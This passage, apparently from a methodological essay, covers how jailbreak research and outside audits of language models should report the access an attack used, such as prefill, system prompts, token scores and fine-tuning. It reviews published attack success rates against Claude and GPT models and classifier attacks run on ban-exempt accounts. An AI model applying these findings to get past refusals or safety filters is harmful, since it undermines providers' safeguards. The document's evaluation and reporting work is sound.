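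Providers can also restore features they have removed. Claude Opus 4.6 rejects prefill, so a test without prefill currently matches what its callers can do. If Anthropic restored prefill, that test would not measure the new risk, and the model might never have been exposed to prefill attacks. Log probabilities became available again on GPT-5.4 after developers had run into errors, which shows that a provider can restore a feature without announcing a new model.

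Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the default system prompt in most of their tests because they thought providers might later restrict access to it. A success that needs only a user message still applies after a provider withdraws scores, prefill and system prompts, as long as the model and its filters stay the same. If an attack fails with only a user message, evaluators have to test again whenever the provider adds one of these features.

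## Access given to outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can test only with the access a provider agrees to give. Government institutes and private organisations sometimes examine a model before its release, under terms not offered to ordinary customers. Their access may be weaker than, equal to, or stronger than a real attacker's, which affects how much a failed attack proves.

Meta's tests of its Llama models are an example of weaker access. Anyone can download these models and change their weights, but Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks that alter the model, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out. Even if every attack prompt failed in Meta's tests, someone who downloads the model might still succeed after a little fine-tuning.

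Andriushchenko and colleagues used the features that each provider offered its API customers, so they had the same access as the attackers they were concerned with. Their successes show directly what a customer could do at the time, but a failure would have shown only that this attack did not work within its budget.

Davies and colleagues had stronger access than ordinary customers because their accounts were exempt from bans. Their success therefore doesn't show that a customer could do the same. If such a long search had failed, that would have been good evidence that customers using similar methods would fail too.

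### The case against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries and read the outputs will miss serious problems. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had received only this access and limited documentation.

Auditors can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a request fails, they may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it, and so can't predict what would happen if an attacker got past the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying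 fault.

Auditors with the weights can use gradients to search for attacks, change the values computed inside the model, and fine-tune it to check whether harmful knowledge is still there. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text than on images, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. But gradient searches also find unintelligible prompts that a person would be very unlikely to think of, so the case for deeper access doesn't depend on gradients finding the best jailbreak.

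Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors must disclose their access and methods, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing both. They warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it leads regulators or the public to trust a system without good reason. Their paper is mostly argument and a review of earlier research, but Che and colleagues later tested one of its main claims, that deeper access also helps auditors assess models that the public can only query.

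### Can tampering predict what prompts will do?

Che and colleagues asked whether evaluators could use attacks that change a model to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has yet invented. They began with unlearning, which is training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to target knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added one published model, for a total of 65.

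They attacked every version with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Two of the tampering attacks altered the model's internal values, one removed some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. A multiple-choice biology test, on which guessing scores about 25 percent, measured how much knowledge each attack recovered. The table gives scores for the original model and the best version from five of the methods.

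| Model | What the unlearning method does | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | Disturbs internal values on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | Redirects internal values on the topic | 26% | 28% | 66% |
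| GradDiff | Makes hazardous text less likely and keeps other text likely | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR withstood tampering best, but its model often had trouble producing fluent text, so its resistance has little practical value. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points, because the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

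On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that it had kept private from the paper's other authors, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. In these experiments, an evaluator who found that fine-tuning recovered little could usually have expected prompts to recover little too.

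This cautious estimate can be far too high. For the best version from each of the eight methods, the strongest tampering attack scored 7 to 40 points above the strongest prompt attack. With representation rerouting, prompts recovered 2 points and tampering recovered 40. A developer who sold this model without fine-tuning access could fairly object that the tampering result overstates what those prompts could do. But three of the five prompt attacks used gradients or token scores, so even the prompt results don't show what an attacker with text-only access could find.

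Predicting how well prompt attacks will work is a different task from estimating an upper limit on their success. Altering internal values, removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text all recovered more knowledge from model versions that were also more vulnerable to prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack, including tampering among the four improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but it didn't help predict the average prompt attack's success. Success on one biology test also didn't reliably predict results on a different one from the UK institute.

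The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of nine versions of the same Llama model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. The exception was a version that its developer had trained to comply with everything. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and these prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to rule one out. They also tried Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The success of single-turn tampering attacks correlated with Cascade's but generally did not exceed it, so fine-tuning did not give a dependable upper limit on the success of the strongest jailbreak they tested.

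All of these models derive from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the 65 versions include successive stages of the same training runs, so the result on 64 of 65 is much weaker evidence than 64 independent confirmations. Evaluators could repeat the comparison more widely with *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that runs a common set of tampering attacks and measures both the model's general ability and its willingness to answer harmful requests after each one.

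### Charnock and colleagues' three access levels

In July 2025, the European Union published guidance on the access that outside evaluators should get. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, companies that sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

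The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't list what that includes. It allows companies to meet the requirement through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each. They treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, because a company may provide much of one and little of another. In the table, each level includes everything in the levels above it.

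| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without refusal training; written reasoning; classifiers on or off | System prompt, outline of the training data, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Token scores, sampling controls, fine-tuning, classifier responses | Sampling settings, methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
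| AL3 | Internal values, gradients, custom training objectives, the classifiers themselves | Contents of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. They note that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that using best practice or state-of-the-art methods doesn't guarantee compliance.

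Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk. But AL1 can lack access that customers have. AL1 evaluators can query a version of the model without refusal training, which ordinary customers can't do, but they get no token scores and can't fine-tune. Customers can get token scores from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, and some of Microsoft's customers can fine-tune GPT-5, so an AL1 test of either model could miss an attack that a customer could run. Charnock and colleagues cite the AI Evaluator Forum's recommendation that evaluators be able to fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune, which would partly solve this problem.

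One aspect of access can sometimes make up for a small lack of another. For example, evaluators who have token scores need fewer samples for a precise estimate, which helps when time is short. But even complete documentation is a poor substitute for access to the weights when evaluators are looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

### Assurance levels for whole companies

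Brundage and colleagues also propose cumulative levels, but theirs describe how confident an auditor can be about a company, including about whether it is hiding something. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, written reasoning, logits, classifiers on or off | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
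| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals; ability to remove every safeguard | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, weights, hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 includes logits, but the similarly named AL1 from Charnock and colleagues includes no token scores, which they add at AL2. A report that an evaluator had "level 1" access would therefore leave readers unsure whether the test could have included attacks guided by scores.

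At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they are testing. At AAL-2, they also check that the model they received is the one the company has deployed. This matters for tests of safeguards, because a company can swap a classifier or relax a filter's threshold without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to name the model version and safety configuration it covers, and to become invalid when either changes significantly.

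### What testers have actually received

According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), more access than customers get. Both could test several versions of the companies' safety classifiers. They also received classifier scores, details of how the safeguards were built, and lists of known vulnerabilities. An attack that these testers found using the scores might be much harder for a customer to find.

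Charnock and colleagues don't mention whether the institutes could prefill replies, see the model's own token scores, or have requests rejected without risking suspension. A reader would need these details to compare the testers with a particular kind of customer. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access to a closed model.

Testers have also had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, although Sonnet 4 came out before the Code.

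A short evaluation period can leave too little time for attacks that need many queries. If a provider allows 60 queries a minute, an evaluator running day and night can send about 605,000 in a week. Davies and colleagues' attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000, so an evaluator with only a week could not have completed it at that rate. In four weeks, the evaluator could send about 2.4 million. Evaluators also need time to design tests for the particular model and to repeat any that fail for technical reasons.

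### Security, staff time and possible remedies

Developers have reasons to limit access. Carlini and colleagues showed that token scores can reveal a model's hidden dimension. An evaluator's notes on how to defeat a classifier would help criminals if they leaked, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without refusal training to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry one company's methods to another, though Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

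Many proposed remedies let evaluators use a model without being able to copy it. A company could run an evaluator's programs on its own servers and return only the results. Evaluators could first develop their tests on a mock model that they can inspect freely, then submit the finished tests to run on the real one. The company would still have to check what it returns, because some internal values would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights. For the most sensitive material, evaluators could work at the company's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks.

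Brundage and colleagues add that the company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, since it could then train its next model to pass them. One way to protect both sides is a secure enclave, hardware that runs a computation while hiding it from the machine's owner. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

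These arrangements take staff time, and a four-week evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with evaluators and use standard terms instead of negotiating each contract separately. They consider AL2 feasible for frontier companies today because existing technical and legal safeguards could probably control its security risks. However, if the developer keeps changing the model during a four-week evaluation, the evaluators may end up testing a version that the company never releases.

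## How a paper should report the access its attack required

An outside evaluator's contract usually states what the evaluator can see and do, but a researcher who attacks a public service has to describe that access in the paper, and many use a single label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticised researchers for using "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different kinds of attacker, often giving one word several meanings.

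### What existing guidance covers

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim that the defence works is often untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights. They also note that black-box attackers differ in their query limits, feedback and access to training data.

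Their checklist includes describing every attack with all its settings and releasing the code. They wrote it mainly with image classifiers in mind, so it has no item for the system prompt or the start of the reply. It also omits the queries used to develop an attack and the attacker's account.

AEF-1, a newer standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The standard requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary.

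SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, helped to develop AEF-1 and has published its own way of following it. For each evaluation, it discloses which configurations of the model it could use and for how long. If it considers the access insufficient, it explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. An attack paper could do both, but would also need to report details that matter more for a customer, such as query limits and suspensions.

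*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks, so it mainly addresses what a model can do rather than what an attacker needs to get past its refusals.

Public jailbreak benchmarks make results easier to compare, but the attacks being compared may still have had different access to the target model. Andriushchenko and colleagues took many of their comparison figures from one such benchmark, HarmBench, and marked where its requests and judge differed from their own. They report raising the best success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 59 to 96 percent. The earlier figure came from a version of TAP that developed its attacks on another model, while theirs came from a search guided by GPT-4 Turbo's own token scores. Part of the improvement may therefore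 come from better access, but their comparison tables have no column showing what access each attack had.

### The fields of an access statement

An access statement can be a short table near the main results. Each field below prevents a particular mistake.

| Field | What to state | Mistaken conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Dated model snapshot, endpoint, filters and test dates | A result for one version or service holds for all of them |
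| Feedback | What the service returned, and which parts the attack used | The attack needs scores because the service happened to return them |
| Control | Every field the attacker set, including sampling settings | A chat-app user could send the same attack |
| Queries | Calls per request, including failures, and calls spent on development | An attack that takes one call to use took one call to find |
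| Cost | Money spent, and computing time on the attacker's own machines | An attack with few calls to the target is cheap |
| Account | Ordinary, subsidized or exempt; any warnings, blocks or bans | Any customer could have finished the search |
| Knowledge of the defence | Documents, code or inside information used | An outsider would have known how to adapt the attack |
| Surrogates | Every other model used to write, search for or screen attacks | The attacker needed only the target |

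Even careful papers need to distinguish the feedback an attacker observed from the feedback the attack used. Andriushchenko and colleagues' summary table lists the access for GPT-3.5 Turbo as "Logprobs", but the attack beside it, which succeeded on every request, is a written prompt with no search. A provider that read only the access column might wrongly expect to stop this attack by withholding logprobs.

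Development queries need their own entry because their importance depends on how often the attacker reuses the result. If an attacker spends D calls on developing a prompt and then q calls on each of n requests, the average is

(D + nq) / n

calls per request. With D = 20,000 and q = 1, the average is 401 calls for a test set of 50 requests, but only 3 for someone who uses the prompt 10,000 times. A paper that reports one total hides this difference, and one that reports only q makes the attack look as if it cost almost nothing to find.

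Figures for an attack's running time and search steps are more useful as a description of the attack than as evidence that a defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that 4,000 search steps on the open-weight model Llama-3-8B took 20.9 minutes on a single A100 processor. When the search started from an earlier success, fewer than 10 percent of requests needed that many steps, and most needed fewer than 200.

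The account field would show, for instance, that the one-bit attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers ran on accounts exempt from bans.

Knowledge of the defence can matter more than extra feedback. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked R2D2, an open model trained to resist prompts that append a string to a harmful request. Their standard prompt succeeded on 8 percent of requests, and adding a search guided by token scores raised this only to 12 percent. Because they knew how R2D2 had been trained, they switched to a prompt with a different structure, which succeeded on 90 percent without any search.

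Carlini and colleagues, like Nasr and colleagues, assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, but they let a defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it through queries. A filter's threshold would fail the second condition if an attacker could find it by sending slightly different messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked.

### Access to find and access to use

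Access to find is what an attacker needs to discover an attack, and access to use is what someone needs to apply it afterwards.

When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Claude, the access they used to develop the attack differed from the access they used to run it. They used GPT-4's token scores to find a string to add to their written prompt, then sent both to Claude models in an ordinary user message. They also tested the written prompt without the string, so readers can estimate what the string added. The table gives success rates for one try per request.

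| Target | Written prompt alone | Prompt with the string found on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 4% |
| Claude 2.0 | 6% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% |

The two columns come from separate experiments, so other settings may have differed, but differences of 64 and 84 percentage points are too large to attribute to chance. With up to 10 tries, the attack worked on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic withheld scores, which prevented this kind of search on its own models, but two of the five were still vulnerable to a string found with another company's scores.

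The access needed to use the string also varied by target. When Andriushchenko and colleagues moved most of the prompt into the system message, the success rate rose from 4 to 68 percent on Claude 3 Haiku but fell from 86 to 70 percent on Claude 3 Sonnet. A chat-app user could therefore have used the string effectively against Claude 3 Sonnet, but would have needed to control the system prompt to do nearly as well against Claude 3 Haiku.

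A paper should state separately what access was needed to find the attack string and what access is needed to use it. If it says only that the attack "requires log probabilities", a provider that doesn't return them may wrongly conclude that its customers can't use the attack. If it describes the attack only as "text-only", readers may wrongly conclude that someone with a chat window could have discovered it. Once the string is public, the provider's mistake is the more dangerous one, because far more people can copy a string than search for one.

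### The least-access test

An attacker may use features that contribute nothing. A least-access test identifies them by removing one feature at a time and rerunning the attack with the same requests, judge and query budget. If the success rate hardly changes, the attack probably doesn't need that feature.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' appendix has most of this kind of test for prefill. The full attack split the written prompt between the system and user messages and added prefill. The appendix table covers the five models listed under prefill in their summary, again with one try per request.

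| Model | Full attack | No prefill | No system message | Prefill without the written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 92% | 34% | 30% |
| Claude 2.1 | 14% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96% | 0% | 90% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76% | 0% | 76% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 48% | 54% | 36% |

(For the full attack on Claude 3 Haiku, the paper gives 96 percent in one place and 100 percent in another.)

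On Claude 3 Opus, the attack needed prefill but worked equally well without the system message. On Claude 2.0, prefill made no difference to the success rate, although the summary table lists "Prompt + Prefilling Attack". Once Anthropic removed prefill, 92 percent of requests to Claude 2.0 would still have succeeded with control of the system prompt alone, but a reader who relied on the summary might have expected the attack to fail.

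The test is flawed because removing the system message also removed the instructions written in it. On Claude Instant 1.2, an older model, the full attack succeeded on 82 percent of requests, the version without a system message on 32 percent, and prefill without any of the written prompt on 72 percent. The part of the prompt left in the user message apparently made the attack less effective, so the fall to 32 percent doesn't show that the attacker needed the system message.

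To avoid this problem, a researcher who removes a field should move its text into a field the attacker can still write, then adapt the attack again. The missing condition here would put the whole written prompt in the user message and keep prefill. It would show how well the attack works for a caller who can write the start of the reply but not the system prompt.

Removing features one at a time can also mislead if one feature can replace another. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the string found on GPT-4 worked without prefill, and prefill worked without the string. If an attack used both, removing either might barely affect the success rate, and the researcher could wrongly report that neither was necessary. Testing every combination is safest. It takes 2ᵐ conditions for m features, or 8 for three features. The paper can then list every minimal combination that works, as there may be more than one.

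A paper should also define what counts as the attack working. With 50 requests, a drop in the success rate from 76 to 72 percent is only two requests, so it is better to report the rate for each combination of access features than to label each feature necessary or unnecessary. The results apply only to the attack tested.

### The statement filled in for Claude 3 Opus

Andriushchenko and colleagues' summary table uses three labels for access: "Full" for open-weight models, "Logprobs" for OpenAI's models and "Tokens" for Anthropic's. The last two describe the feedback an attacker receives but not which parts of the input the attacker controls. "Tokens" therefore covers the five attacks that used prefill and a system message as well as the one on Claude 3 Sonnet, which needed only a user message.

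Here is an access statement for one of the five, the attack on Claude 3 Opus.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's API; dated snapshot and test dates not given |
| Feedback | Text of the reply, with no token scores; a GPT-4 judge decided whether an attempt had succeeded |
| Control | System message, user message and start of the reply |
| Queries | One try per request for 76% success, up to 10 for 100%; development calls not given |
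| Cost | Not given; the attack needed no automated search |
| Account | Free evaluation access from Anthropic; rules on suspension not given |
| Knowledge of the defence | Public documentation of prefill; no inside information reported |
| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 Turbo, used to tune the written prompt |
| Least access to use | A user message and prefill |

The attack took few calls to run. It succeeded on the first try for 38 of the 50 requests. If the researchers stopped trying each request once it succeeded, the other 12 took at most nine more calls each, for a total of no more than 158. Developing the attack could easily have taken more calls, because the researchers tuned the prompt's rules one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

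The paper discloses most of what this statement needs, but a reader has to assemble it from several places. The summary table lists prefill next to the "Tokens" label, and the text and appendix explain which parts of the prompt went where. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report results for 1, 10 and 100 tries, give dated snapshots for the OpenAI models, and disclose the free access in the acknowledgements. They released their code, logs and attack texts.

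A single statement would also have made one inconsistency easier to spot. The paper's setup description states that the researchers changed system prompts only for Claude, but the appendix shows that their customized attack on GPT-4o also used a system message.

### A parallel statement for a defence

A defence paper should state the strongest access it tested, list what it left untested, and explain why. Readers should treat a feature that no customer has differently from one that the researchers had no time to test. Suppose a company tests a new training method and reports these results for its API.

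| Attacker's access | Calls per request | Best attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User message, text replies | 500 | 6% |
| The same, plus top-20 scores | 500 | 4% |
| The same, plus own system prompt | 500 | 11% |
| Prefill | – | Not tested; the API doesn't offer it |
| Fine-tuning | – | Not tested; some customers have it |

The second row must underestimate what the attacker could achieve, because someone who sees scores can also run the text-only attack. The attack that used scores was probably weak or badly tuned.

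Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. If the attacks without gradients do better, the defence may only be hiding useful gradients and leaving the model as vulnerable as before, a problem called gradient masking. In their checklist, they also suggest trying at least one attack without gradients, one with hard-label feedback, and one transferred from a similar model.

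They recommend combining attacks request by request. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 20 of 50 requests. An attacker who tries both succeeds on 40 percent of requests if the two sets of 20 are identical, and on 80 percent if they don't overlap. A paper that reports only its best single attack would give 40 percent in both cases.

The list of untested features also affects what later researchers may claim. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers can claim to have broken a defence only if their attack stays within the threat model its developers stated. If the company above claimed robustness only against callers without fine-tuning access, a successful fine-tuning attack would not refute that claim. The attack would still matter to the company's customers, who could have seen from the last row that nobody had tested it.

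### Dual-use detail, page limits and changing services

Publishing more about an attack could help others repeat it. Most of an access statement carries little of this risk, because it lists the features the attacker used and omits the attack text. Customers can already check a provider's documentation to see whether they can use prefill, for example. Other entries are more sensitive, such as an undocumented weakness in a filter or a provider's failure to suspend an account after thousands of blocked calls.

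SecureBio's rules for its own reports are a reasonable compromise. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. Developers can point out confidential business information before publication, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. Researchers who publish attacks could similarly give a range for a sensitive figure, state that they have withheld the exact value, and share that value with the provider.

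Page limits are a weaker objection, because a table of eight or nine short rows would fit in most papers, with the details in an appendix. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that authors may struggle to specify a defence completely within the eight pages that many conferences allow, and they recommend releasing code partly for this reason. Leaving out details also makes more work for other researchers. Carlini and colleagues report that a team re-examining defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

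A complete checklist can still give false confidence. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not. A complete access statement can also give false confidence, since authors can fill in every field accurately for a weak attack.

Nothing a paper reports can make its attack reproducible after the provider has retired the model or removed a feature the attack needs. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep stable access to the same model after newer versions replace it, partly so that others can replicate their results. Few researchers outside the company are likely to have such access. But if the paper reports the dated snapshot and the features used, a later team that fails to replicate the attack can at least tell whether its result contradicts the original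 or only reflects a change in the service.

Saved replies also let others check the judging, or apply a different judge, after the model is no longer available. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared four judges on the results of their strongest attacks, and the success rate on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, ranged from 86 to 100 percent depending on the judge.
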